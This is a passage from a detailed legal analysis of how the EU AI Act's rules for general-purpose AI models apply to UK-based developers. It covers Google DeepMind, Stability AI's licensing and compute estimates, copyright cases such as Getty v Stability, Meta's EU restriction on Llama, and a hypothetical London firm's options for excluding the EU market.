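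A British developer with a subsidiary in Paris can therefore either remain the provider and appoint the subsidiary as its representative, or arrange for the subsidiary to be the provider. To be the provider, the subsidiary must have had the model developed and must release it under its own name or trademark. It would then owe all the provider's duties itself, whereas a representative has fewer tasks.

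### What the London laboratory still has to do

Based on Google's description of its structure, the AI Office would send a formal request about Gemini to Google Ireland. The London laboratory would have no direct obligation to the AI Office, but its staff would have to provide much of the answer.

According to *EU AI Act*, a table of the duties by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the technical file must include the number of parameters, the reasons for the main design choices and where the data came from. For a model with systemic risk, which Gemini 3 Pro almost certainly is, the file must also describe the evaluation methods and results, any adversarial testing, and how the software components fit together. The people who trained and tested the model have this information, and many of them work in London or California.

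Google Ireland therefore needs enough control over its sister companies to meet its duties. It must be able to get test results, have the model changed if the risk assessment shows that this is necessary, and influence the security of the hardware, which other Google companies may own. If the London laboratory refused to cooperate, it might breach an agreement within the group, but Google Ireland would be the company breaking EU law.

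The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission is particularly hard to apply to a corporate group. The laboratory may know months before Google Ireland is told that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP. Chapter V does not specify whether one group company's knowledge counts as another's. The Commission would probably say that it does, since otherwise a group could postpone the deadline by not telling its subsidiary.

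### Models released under DeepMind's own name

If DeepMind's British company released a general-purpose model in the EU as its own product, the company would itself become a provider in a third country.

Gemma 4 looks like a Google product that DeepMind developed. Foxxe Labs' *Ireland Establishes Central AI Office as Google Releases Gemma 4 Open Models* attributes the April 2026 release to Google DeepMind. But *Gemma 4* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, gives a page for the model on the sharing site Hugging Face that is under the account name "google", and Google's own summary lists Google Ireland as the provider.

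If the British company had released Gemma 4 under its own name, it would have been the provider even though Hugging Face hosts the files. Its duties would probably have been light, because Foxxe Labs report that Gemma 4 has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. If the release also met the other open-source conditions, the company would have needed only a copyright policy and a training summary, and would not have had to appoint a representative.

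That exemption would not apply if the model posed systemic risk, but Gemma 4 is probably too small. Its largest version has 31 billion parameters and, by the usual rule of thumb for training compute, would need about 54 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's best-known scientific model, is a simpler case. It predicts the structures of proteins and, in its latest major version, how they bind to other molecules. It performs only a narrow group of tasks and doesn't generate language, images or video, so it doesn't meet the Commission's indicative test for general-purpose models, however much computation went into it. DeepMind could therefore release AlphaFold in Europe under its own name without coming under Chapter V. A science tool built on Gemini would be different, because Gemini would still be a general-purpose model and its provider would still have duties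 under that chapter.

### An American company with a London research office

OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, also have offices in London. If one of them moved half its researchers there but continued to release its models through its American company, that company would remain the provider. The London office would have no duties under Chapter V, even if its staff had designed the model and run every safety test.

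An American laboratory with only an office in London would be in almost the same legal position as Google is with Gemini. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Article 3(3) does not mention headquarters. It also would not matter whether the London staff worked for a branch of the American company or for a separate British subsidiary, as long as the subsidiary did the research for the parent and released nothing itself. The main difference from Google is that an American provider would need a representative in the EU.

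### Google's signature and its reservations

Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the Code of Practice. Two days later, Euronews listed it among the first 26 signatories (Kroet, 2025). MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that Google would sign without opting out of any measure.

The signature does not help to identify the provider, because the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the signatory only as "Google". If Google LLC signed and Google Ireland is the provider, someone could ask whether the Irish company may rely on the signature. The AI Office is unlikely to pursue the question while the whole group follows the Code.

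In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said that the Code's final text was closer to Europe's economic goals than the first version, but that the Act and the Code still risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe. It was specifically concerned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Google also said that it would work with the AI Office to keep the Code proportionate, and that AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to Europe's economy by 2034.

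These reservations have no legal effect, since Google accepted the whole Code. The complaint about approvals is the least accurate about the law, because Chapter V does not require official approval before release. However, the Code asks signatories to give the AI Office a safety report on their most capable models around the time of release, and preparing it could delay a launch. The Act requires the Commission to keep the technical file confidential, so the concern about trade secrets applies mainly to the training summary, which is public.

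Google has disclosed little in that summary. The template asks for a list of large public datasets, but Google names none and says only that they cover sectors such as education, government, law and research. AIAL gave the Gemma 4 summary 59.54% for transparency overall but 6.92% for the section on public datasets, and noted that it was almost the same as the one for Gemini 3 Pro. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) also criticised Google for covering a whole family of models in one document despite significant differences in their training. Google has a reasonable defence on that point. It says the later Gemini models in the family are based on Gemini 3 Pro, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same one throughout its life unless another company significantly modifies it.

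The summaries' dates are harder to defend. The Commission's notice on the template says a provider should publish the summary no later than the model's release in the EU. Google's summaries for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4 are both marked as version 1. The first is dated more than seven months after the model's release, and the second is dated 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin to impose fines.

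## Stability AI: a British company that releases open weights

Stability AI is the clearest example of a model provider established in the United Kingdom. Google gave the provider's role for Gemini to an Irish subsidiary, whereas the copyright notice in Stability's standard licence names its London company, Stability AI Ltd. Stability is not a frontier developer. Training its best-known image models probably took around a hundredth, or less, of the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so only the basic tier of Chapter V is relevant. How much of that tier applies depends on whether a given Stability model is general-purpose and whether releasing its weights qualifies it for the open-source exemption.

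### Why a download is a placing on the market

Stability publishes the weights of many of its models on Hugging Face, where users in the EU can download them. The European Commission lists downloads, along with APIs and cloud services, as ways of making a model available on the Union market, and Recital 97 of the Act also mentions direct download. The downloads are free but still part of a commercial activity, because Stability sells licences for the same models to larger businesses. A hobbyist who uploads a model non-commercially would have a better case for being outside the Act's scope.

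A British company could still argue that a web page open to everyone is not aimed at Europe. EU market surveillance rules treat a product sold online as available on the EU market if the offer targets users there, but it is unclear whether the same test applies to models. The argument would not help a company with paying customers in the EU.

Stability can close an online service to European users, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded or change the date a model was first released. Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, came out in October 2024, so if it is a general-purpose model, Stability has until August 2027 to comply.

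### The compute behind Stable Diffusion

CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* gives enough detail to check whether the original 2022 version of the model meets the 10^23 FLOP criterion. The card lists Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser as the developers. CompVis is a university research group in Munich, and Stability supplied computing time, so it is debatable whether Stability was the provider of that version, but this does not affect the FLOP calculation.

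The card reports 150,000 hours on A100 chips, made by Nvidia. It also describes a cluster of 256 chips, so the figure must be the total for all of them, equal to about 24 days of training on the full cluster. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. The European Commission accepts a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies chip time by peak speed and by the share of that speed the chips actually reached (the utilisation):

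- Chip time: 150,000 hours × 3,600 seconds = 5.4 × 10^8 seconds
- At full utilisation: 5.4 × 10^8 × 3.12 × 10^14 = about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP
- At 30% utilisation: about 5 × 10^22 FLOP

Full utilisation is unrealistic, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The first Stable Diffusion would have crossed the 10^23 FLOP threshold only if utilisation had been above about 59%. About 30% is more plausible, which puts the model at about half the threshold. If the training used 32-bit arithmetic, the chips' peak speed would be half as high, and even full utilisation would give less than 10^23 FLOP.

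The least certain part of this estimate is which versions of the model the 150,000 hours cover. The card describes four successive versions but gives a single figure for "Stable Diffusion v1", which suggests that the figure is a total for all four. If it covers only the first version, which accounts for less than a third of the listed training steps, the total for all four would be at least 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP at the same utilisation.

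The guidelines allow providers to use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%, including one based on the model's architecture. Under Recital 111, providers have to count the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as well as the main training run. Stable Diffusion also relies on CLIP, a text encoder that OpenAI had already trained, probably with about 10^22 FLOP. Adding that would not bring the 30% estimate up to the threshold.

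Stability's later image models are probably close to the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The 2024 Stable Diffusion 3 paper reports about 5 × 10^22 FLOP for a version with 8 billion parameters. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is about the same size, and further training could have taken it past the threshold. Even then, Stability could invoke the exception for models that perform only a narrow task. Few text-to-image models would qualify, because the Commission considers that the range of images they can generate lets them serve many different tasks. Stability's audio models have a better chance of qualifying if they generate only music or only sound effects.

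The company's language models are easier to classify. Stability trained Stable LM 2 12B, released in April 2024, on 2 trillion tokens. The model has 12.1 billion parameters, so the usual rule of thumb puts its training compute at 6 × 1.21 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12, or about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and more if the training went through the data twice. Because it also generates text, it passes the indicative test, so Stability has almost certainly released at least one general-purpose model. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take nearly seventy times as much compute.

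### What the open-source exemption removes

The exemption removes the documentation duties and the need to appoint an authorised representative. Not needing a representative may help a British company most, because no outside party then has a duty to report problems to the AI Office.

The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. Openness can replace some of the paperwork because anyone can inspect the weights and read about the architecture. But publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what data went into it or how the developer respected copyright (Recital 104). For example, a researcher who downloads Stable Diffusion can't derive a list of the photographs used to train it.

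The exemption doesn't cover models that present systemic risk, since publishing the weights doesn't make a dangerous capability less dangerous and can make it harder to control. A company can't add a safeguard to copies it no longer controls, and Recital 112 notes that the measures the Act requires may be harder to take after an open release. None of Stability's known models is close to presenting systemic risk.

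### Why Stability's licence probably fails the test

To qualify for the exemption, a model needs a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and must not monetise the model.

Stability AI's Community License meets only part of this. Individuals and small companies can use the models commercially without paying, but they must register. If a company and its affiliates together earn more than $1 million a year in revenue, its licence ends, even if none of that money comes from the models. It must then request another licence, which Stability AI may refuse at its sole discretion. The only exception is for customers who receive a model from a licensee as part of a finished product. ConductAtlas' *Revenue-Based License Threshold*, an entry from a service that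 tracks companies' terms, shows that the limit was still in place in July 2026 and that companies above it had to pay for an enterprise licence.

The guidelines rule out licences that restrict use above a certain scale or require a separate commercial licence for some uses. A revenue limit has much the same effect as these restrictions. The fee is also a direct form of monetisation, since larger companies pay for permission to use the model itself.

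Stability could respond that the exemption from the documentation duties in Article 53(2) doesn't mention revenue or monetisation, and that the guidelines aren't binding. This defence is weak because the article requires a "free and open-source" licence that allows use, and Stability's licence gives a mid-sized company no right to use the model until Stability agrees. Stability would have a stronger case if it argued that its model isn't general-purpose.

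Stability has described the licence in terms of its "core open source principles". In a Hugging Face post titled *Incorrect statement on website related to Stability AI Community License*, JLouisBiz called that description wrong and deceptive. The post has no legal authority, but it applies roughly the right test, which is whether the licence takes rights away from some users, regardless of the company's philosophy.

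The first Stable Diffusion had a different licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which allows commercial use without a revenue limit but prohibits certain harmful uses. The Commission accepts proportionate restrictions based on safety, so this licence has a better chance of qualifying. Some of its prohibitions, such as the one on giving medical advice, may still be too broad.

If Stability's current licence does not qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, the company has to meet the full basic tier for any general-purpose model it releases under that licence, including appointing a representative in the EU. It could avoid some of these obligations by switching to a licence such as Apache 2.0, which Google uses for Gemma 4, but it would lose the fees from larger companies. Preparing two sets of documents and paying a representative would probably cost less than losing those fees.

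### A copyright duty that covers training abroad

A provider's copyright policy must respect opt-outs made under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. That article allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material) unless the rights holder has opted out. Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, the policy should also cover training outside the EU. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that the recital extends the policy duty in this way, but not the separate duty to publish a training summary.

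According to its model card, the first Stable Diffusion was trained on Amazon's servers in the eastern United States. Under American law, whether the developers could copy a French photographer's pictures there depends largely on fair use, and an opt-out under the EU directive wouldn't decide the matter. But a provider that released a similar model in the EU today would need a policy for finding and respecting such opt-outs.

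Critics say that this exports EU copyright law. Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs copying within its borders, and MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) places Recital 106 at the centre of the dispute for that reason. The article reports copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais's view that the recital creates more confusion than clarity. *Copyright the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) treats the Act's provisions and EU copyright law as legally distinct and examines whether the Act improperly extends its reach beyond Europe. *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence* (Milejska, 2026) argues that the conflict between territorial copyright and the EU's wish to set global standards leaves developers outside the EU uncertain about the law. Slaughter and May report that the issue was also discussed at length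 during the drafting of the Code of Practice.

The critics have a good textual argument. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright". If EU copyright law doesn't apply to copying in Virginia, a developer can comply with it there without doing anything. Only the recital clearly requires more, and a recital can't add a duty that the article lacks.

The case for the EU starts from the point that Recital 106 sets a condition of market access rather than creating a copyright claim. Under the recital, a provider should have a certain kind of policy before it sells in the EU, much as airlines had to account for emissions over the Atlantic before landing at EU airports. This does not make lawful copying in Virginia an infringement or give the French photographer a right to damages. Without the condition, a developer in Paris would have to leave out works whose owners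 had opted out, while a competitor could train on them elsewhere and sell the resulting model in Paris.

This answers the objection that the EU lacks the power to impose such a duty, but it doesn't settle whether the legislature imposed it. The article specifically mentions identifying and complying with opt-outs, which could be a separate requirement that applies wherever the training happens. That reading fits the recital and prevents developers from avoiding the rule by renting servers abroad. A court would probably adopt this reading, but the drafting is less clear than it should be for such an important rule.

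Copying for a single project can also take place in more than one country. Stable Diffusion's training data came from LAION, a German non-profit that compiled links to billions of captioned images. Scannell (2025), in *All AIs on the EU AI Act's Copyright Provisions*, discusses a 2024 Hamburg court decision on LAION alongside the problem of extraterritorial reach. The court held that an exception for scientific research allowed LAION to download a photographer's picture to check it against its caption. German law applied because that copying took place in Germany. The territorial dispute over Recital 106 concerns only the later training, which was a separate act in the United States.

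### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on generative AI and copyright. Its first case on the subject is *Like Company v Google Ireland* (C-250/25), which Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed as under deliberation in late November 2026. A Hungarian court referred the case in April 2025, and the Court of Justice heard it in March 2026. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered a non-binding opinion on 3 November.

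Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, claims that Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. According to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training. There was no evidence that Google had trained on these articles, and the press publishers' right that Like Company relies on covers only "online use", which in his view doesn't include training. He nevertheless concluded that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training.

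Szpunar was less favourable to Google on the chatbot's answers. A chatbot that retrieves an article may infringe the publisher's right if, for example, it gets around a paywall or its answer reproduces the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. An answer that only reports the facts does not infringe. These points matter less to Stability, because a downloaded image model doesn't fetch news articles to answer questions.

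*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) also considers whether EU copyright law can protect works against training outside the EU. But this is in the hypothetical half of the opinion, where Szpunar expresses some views only provisionally, and the judges may leave the question for another case. Even a full answer might not settle what Article 53(1)(c) requires, because the case concerns copyright law.

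If the Court agrees that the exception covers training, EU law will be fairly permissive towards developers, and rights holders will depend mainly on their opt-outs. The copyright policy would then matter more, since providers use it to find those opt-outs and keep the works they cover out of training data.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Stability's training abroad has already been an issue in the English courts. Getty Images, the photo agency, sued the company in London, claiming among other things that it had used Getty's pictures to train Stable Diffusion. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* records that by trial Getty accepted there was no evidence that the model had been trained and developed in the UK. Getty dropped its claims over training and over the images the model produced, which also ended a linked database claim. The High Court therefore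 did not decide whether training a model on copyright works in Britain is lawful. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, the judge later had wording added to the court's order to make this clear.

The main remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in infringing copies, even if someone else made them. Under British law, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article because training it in Britain would have involved unlawful copying.

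On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim. She accepted that an "article" can be intangible (Wilkins, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, 2025), so model weights are not excluded just because they are data. But she found that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy because it does not store or contain the works it was trained on. Getty won only a limited finding of trade mark infringement. Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) notes that recognising intangible articles appears to depart from EU copyright principles.

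The finding about storage is particularly important for a company that releases open weights because, if the weights contained copies, every download could involve copying in the user's country. Local copyright law would then apply regardless of where the model was trained. The Stable Diffusion model card reports "some degree of memorization" of images that appeared more than once in the training data, so the finding may not hold for every image. A week after the English judgment, a Munich court reached a different result about text, holding in a case against OpenAI that a language model that had memorised song lyrics contained reproductions of them.

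Getty's appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy". *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, on the legal blog IPKat, reports that the judge let Getty appeal on this point in December 2025 but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. Tobitt (2025), in the trade publication Press Gazette, quotes the judge's reason that the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". In November 2026, Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty would put its case to the Court of Appeal that week. The judgment still appeared to be pending in early December.

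For now, British copyright law is stricter than EU law on models trained domestically and more lenient on models trained abroad. Britain's exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company training a commercial model in London would usually need permission to copy protected works. If it trains the model in Virginia and brings the weights to London, Britain does not require the copyright policy that the EU does, and under the High Court's ruling the model is not an infringing copy.

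A win for Getty would change that. The courts would then ask whether training done abroad would have infringed copyright if it had been done in Britain. British law would apply its copyright standards to foreign training more forcefully than Recital 106 does, because a rights holder could sue for damages and ask a court to stop the model's distribution in the UK.

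## Keeping a model out of the EU

A British developer that never places a general-purpose model on the EU market has no duties under Chapter V. Turning away European customers is not enough to stay off that market, because a buyer elsewhere can build the model into a product and sell that product in the EU. The Commission lets developers address this by explicitly excluding the EU. The American company Meta had already restricted some of its Llama models in Europe, but in a way that would probably fail the Commission's test.

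### Meta's restriction on Llama

Meta released Llama 3.2, a family of language models with downloadable weights, in September 2024. Its most powerful versions are multimodal, meaning they accept images as well as text. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* required users to follow a separate acceptable use policy, which granted no rights in the multimodal models to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with a "principal place of business" there. Durner's blog post *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* reported at the time that the models' pages on Hugging Face also carried a notice barring access from the EU.

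Slator's *Llama 3.2 Launch*, a trade press report, attributed the restriction to concerns about complying with the GDPR. The restriction was not designed for the AI Act's Chapter V, which did not yet apply.

Meta's clause applies according to where the licensee is based, not where the model is used. It exempts end users of products that contain the models. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* also allows a company based outside the EU to sell such products in the EU and to have developers in its EU office work on them. Under the same guidance, a non-EU subsidiary of an EU company may use the models, provided its EU affiliates take no part in development or distribution. So a Leeds company could build one of these models into an app and sell it in Berlin, but a Berlin company would have no right to build the same app.

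Meta kept the restriction for later releases. The wording in its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* is almost identical, and the FAQ also lists the restriction for Llama 3.3. Meta has since added a newer model family, Muse, to its developer site, but the FAQ discusses the EU restriction only for Llama.

The Chinese company Tencent released the image generator HunyuanImage 3.0 in September 2025 under a licence that does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). A Leeds company therefore gets no rights under that licence to use the model in Britain or to sell a product containing it in Berlin.

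### The Commission's exclusion rule

The rule is in paragraphs 57 to 59 of the Commission's 2025 guidelines. Under paragraph 57, a developer that supplies its model to another company on the EU market is the provider of the model, and the company that builds a system on it may be the provider of the system.

If a developer supplies a model outside the EU to a company that then sells a system containing it in the EU, the European Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market when the system is (paragraph 58). Under paragraph 59, the original developer is the provider unless it has excluded the model's distribution and use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into systems intended for the EU. If the developer has made such an exclusion, the company that brought the system into the EU becomes the provider of the model as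 well.

The Commission wants every model used in the EU to comply, and it also hints at a legal argument in a footnote to paragraph 59. The footnote refers to the definition of making a model available, which is supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market. Arguably, a developer supplies its model for use in the EU if it licenses the model with no territorial limit, but not if it excludes the EU. The exclusion would then be evidence of what the developer supplied, which would explain how the Commission could create an exception that the Act doesn't mention.

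In April 2025, the AI Office's draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, proposed that a developer would be the provider whether it had supplied the model "on or outside the Union market". The final version gave developers a way to avoid a provider's responsibility and moved it to their customers.

Meta's restriction does not meet the final test, because Meta expressly allows companies outside the EU to sell products containing its models in the EU, which a developer has to rule out. If the Leeds company launched its Llama app in Berlin, the Commission would presumably regard Meta as the model's provider. Meta would have a better argument if a Berlin company used the model in breach of the licence, but a developer that allows its model into the EU by one route will struggle to argue that its exclusion is unequivocal.

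A developer that publishes weights under a licence that excludes Europeans cannot use the open-source exemption, because such a licence is not free and open-source. If the exclusion fails, the developer must therefore meet all the basic-tier obligations.

### Five cases for a London company

Suppose Larkfield, an invented London company, has trained a language model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is fifty times the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model and half the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

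| What Larkfield does | Is it under Chapter V? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access through an API and blocks EU addresses | No, if its terms also rule out products for the EU | High |
| Sells API access only to a Leeds firm, whose product is on sale in Berlin | Yes, unless it has excluded the EU | High that the Commission would say so, moderate that a court would agree |
| Publishes the weights on a public site with no restriction | Yes | Very high |
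| Keeps the model in-house to run a service for EU customers | Yes, if the service depends on the model | High for the Commission, about even for a court |
| Trains and studies the model without releasing it | No | Very high |

#### An API that blocks EU addresses

Blocking EU internet addresses stops most people there from using the API directly. A few will get around it with a VPN, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. It would be hard to argue that Larkfield supplies the model for use in the EU when someone there has bypassed its block. In *Google v CNIL*, the Court of Justice also did not require a perfect barrier, although that case concerned a different law.

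Business customers are the bigger problem, because the block checks the IP address of the machine that calls the API. If a Manchester start-up serves Spanish users from a Manchester server, the block lets the requests through, and only the contract covers that case. A company registered in Lyon could also rent a server in London, and Larkfield would then have an EU customer despite the UK address. Larkfield should at least check where its customers are established and where they pay from.

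#### An API sold to a Leeds firm

If Larkfield's contract with the Leeds firm doesn't mention the EU, paragraph 58 applies and Larkfield becomes a provider on the day the Leeds product goes on sale in Berlin. Article 54 requires it to appoint an EU representative before the model reaches the market, so Larkfield could be in breach before it hears of the launch. A court might not agree that Larkfield meets the definition of placing the model on the market, since Larkfield itself supplied nothing to anyone in the EU.

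An exclusion in the contract would make the Leeds firm the provider, but it works less well for an API than for a one-off sale. When a customer in Berlin types a question into the Leeds product, Larkfield's servers answer it and Larkfield charges for it. If Larkfield knows about the Berlin customers and keeps serving them, the Commission could reasonably treat the clause as a sham. Larkfield can cut off the API, whereas a developer that has handed over a copy of the weights usually has no such control.

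#### Weights with no restriction

Larkfield would be in the same position as Stability AI, which places a model on the market by offering it for download. A company that sells anything connected with the model cannot safely rely on arguing that the upload was non-commercial or that the page was not aimed at the EU.

Adding an exclusion later would not take Larkfield outside the Act, because "placing on the market" means the first supply, which has already happened. Larkfield's duties may still be light if its licence qualifies for the open-source exemption.

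If Larkfield had excluded the EU from the start, someone might still copy the weights to a site without that restriction. Paragraph 59 covers only companies that build the model into a system, so it doesn't settle who, if anyone, is the provider of a copy of the weights alone. Larkfield would have the stronger argument that it isn't the provider, particularly if it asked the site to take the copy down.

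#### A model that never leaves the company

Larkfield might use its model to draft market research for clients in Lyon and Milan, who receive finished reports but have no access to the model. Recital 97 exempts a developer from the duties for models when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. Larkfield would not be exempt if its research service could not run without the model. If staff used the model only to summarise their own meetings, the exemption would probably apply.

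The European Commission lists internal use that fails either condition of this exception as an example of placing a model on the market (paragraph 53). It added the example in the final version. The AI Office's draft had referred only to models that a company integrates into its own products or services and makes available on the market.

A court might not follow. Under Article 3(10), making a model available means supplying the model, and Larkfield's clients get reports. Recital 97 describes a case in which the duties "should in any case not apply", and it does not follow that they apply in every other case. Against that, a company could otherwise sell almost anything a model can produce while keeping the model outside the Act, provided that an employee pressed the button. (If Larkfield's tool counts as an AI system, the rule on output used in the EU may apply to the tool in any event.)

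Larkfield's position would be worse if its model had systemic risk, because under Recital 97 such models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This could mean that no internal use of such a model is exempt, even for meeting notes. But Article 2(1)(a) still requires the model to be placed on the EU market, and a recital can't remove that condition. A London laboratory that used such a model solely for its own work in Britain would therefore have a strong case for being outside the Act.

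#### A model still in research

Larkfield has no duties for a model it trains in London and never releases. The definition of a general-purpose model already leaves out such a model, and Article 2 has two further exclusions.

Article 2(6) exempts from the Act models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It would apply to a model that Larkfield built to study how language models learn and shared with scientists in Munich for the same purpose. A commercial prototype falls instead under Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before release. That exclusion ends once the model is on the market, and Recital 97 confirms that the developer must then comply.

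A developer is most likely to lose this protection by accident when it runs trials with the public. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) note that Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If Larkfield invited 500 people in Munich to try a pre-release version, it would have to argue that this was not a commercial supply. Making the trial free would not be enough, because free supply counts too. The Commission also expects a developer to notify it before training ends if training will exceed 10^25 FLOP and the developer plans to release the model in the EU.

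### What would prove an exclusion

The Commission has not said what makes an exclusion clear and unequivocal. It prescribes no wording and does not say whether a clause in the terms of use is enough. It has written about terms of use twice in 2026, both times about AI systems, and the two documents support different conclusions.

The stricter one is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under paragraph 12, a provider whose examples or marketing promote high-risk uses cannot avoid the high-risk rules merely by excluding those uses in its terms of service. Limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all its materials. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this may be hard to meet, because many companies advertise general-purpose tools for work such as recruitment. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation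 Decoded (2026), the Commission consulted on the draft until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

The European Commission's transparency guidelines of July 2026 are more lenient. Paragraph 10 exempts foreign providers whose output reaches the EU only through incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use, although national authorities may still treat the output itself as non-compliant. Paragraph 13 similarly exempts foreign organisations that use AI systems if their content reaches the EU through channels they could neither foresee nor control. A company that posts a deepfake on the open internet is not exempt, because it is treated as having foreseen that the deepfake would spread to the EU.

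Neither text applies to Chapter V. The high-risk draft interprets "intended purpose", which the Act defines by reference to a provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents, and Chapter V has no such test. Paragraph 12 is also about how people use a system, while an exclusion is about which market a model enters. But the paragraph's reasoning extends easily to exclusions. If Larkfield's terms exclude the EU while its website quotes prices in euros and displays the logos of German customers, the exclusion would not be unequivocal.

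The forgiving approach in the transparency guidelines applies less well to models, because the rule for models starts from the opposite presumption. A developer that has not excluded the EU is the provider when its model arrives there inside someone else's product, and paragraph 59 has no exception for developers that could not have foreseen it. Larkfield therefore can't avoid being the provider by arguing that it didn't foresee the Leeds firm's Berlin launch. That argument might help with the VPN user, or with a customer that secretly breaks the contract, but in those cases Larkfield has already excluded the EU.

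Slaughter and May argue that the Commission should describe safe harbours. They expect system providers to combine strict terms with persistent notices to users and, where possible, technical measures that limit how much output reaches the EU.

A model developer should still start with the contract. It should forbid distributing or using the model in the EU, forbid building it into any system meant for the EU, and require customers to impose the same terms on their own customers. It would be prudent to name Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein too, in case the Act comes to apply there. Address blocks and billing checks show that the company meant these terms. Records of how it responded to breaches may be the most persuasive evidence, because cutting off a paying customer takes more commitment than including a standard clause.

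In a dispute, the Commission would have to prove that Larkfield had placed the model on the market. In practice, though, Larkfield would have to produce the contracts showing the exclusion, because nobody else has them. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the EU courts generally expect the Commission to follow its own published guidelines unless it can justify departing from them, so a fine on a developer that had met paragraph 59 would be hard to defend.

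### The burden on downstream firms

A clear exclusion helps Larkfield by making the Leeds firm responsible for a model it did not train. The firm is a small software company and could not meet most of the resulting obligations, however much it spent. It would need a technical file on the training process and a public summary of the training data, and Larkfield may refuse to give it the information for either. It would need a copyright policy, though the copying happened before it was involved. As a British company, it would also need a representative in the EU. If the model had systemic risk, the firm would have to run adversarial tests and protect the hardware, which for an API is in another company's data centre.

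The Commission requires much less of companies that modify models. Even one that uses enough compute to become a provider has to document only its own changes (paragraph 68). Paragraph 59 has no equivalent limit, so a company that brings an excluded model into the EU without changing it appears to have to document the whole model.

The best reply is that the Leeds firm had a choice. The developer's exclusion counts only if it is clear and unequivocal. This also protects the firm, because a vague clause leaves responsibility with the developer. A firm that has read a clear exclusion can use another model, ask Larkfield for permission and the documents, or decide not to launch in Berlin. The alternative in the draft was harsher on developers because it would have made Larkfield responsible for a launch it had forbidden.

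This reply works when the two companies deal directly with each other. It is weaker when the model has passed through a reseller, or when a developer in Leeds has downloaded a copy that somebody else uploaded without the original licence. The test in paragraph 59 is whether the original developer excluded the EU, regardless of whether the firm at the end of the chain knew about the exclusion.

The Leeds firm also has a legal defence. Under Article 3(3), a provider must have developed the model or had it developed, but the firm only bought access to a finished one. Article 25 makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on somebody else's system, but Chapter V has no such provision. A court that read the definition literally would find that the Leeds firm was not the provider. It would then have to decide whether Larkfield was the provider or whether the model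 had none.

In practice, paragraph 59 works as a ban. The Leeds firm can't meet the duties, so it can't lawfully sell the product in Berlin without Larkfield's help. That is sensible if the aim is to keep undocumented models out of the EU, but the Commission would have been clearer, and fairer to small firms, if it had said so directly.

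## Whether testing by the UK AI Security Institute counts under EU law

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, can support a provider's own evaluation of a model with systemic risk and can meet part of the Code of Practice's requirements on outside evaluators. They don't fulfil any Chapter V duty by themselves, and a good result doesn't bind the AI Office. A company like Stability AI, whose models are far below the systemic-risk threshold, has no evaluation duty that the tests could help meet.

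### What AISI does and on what terms

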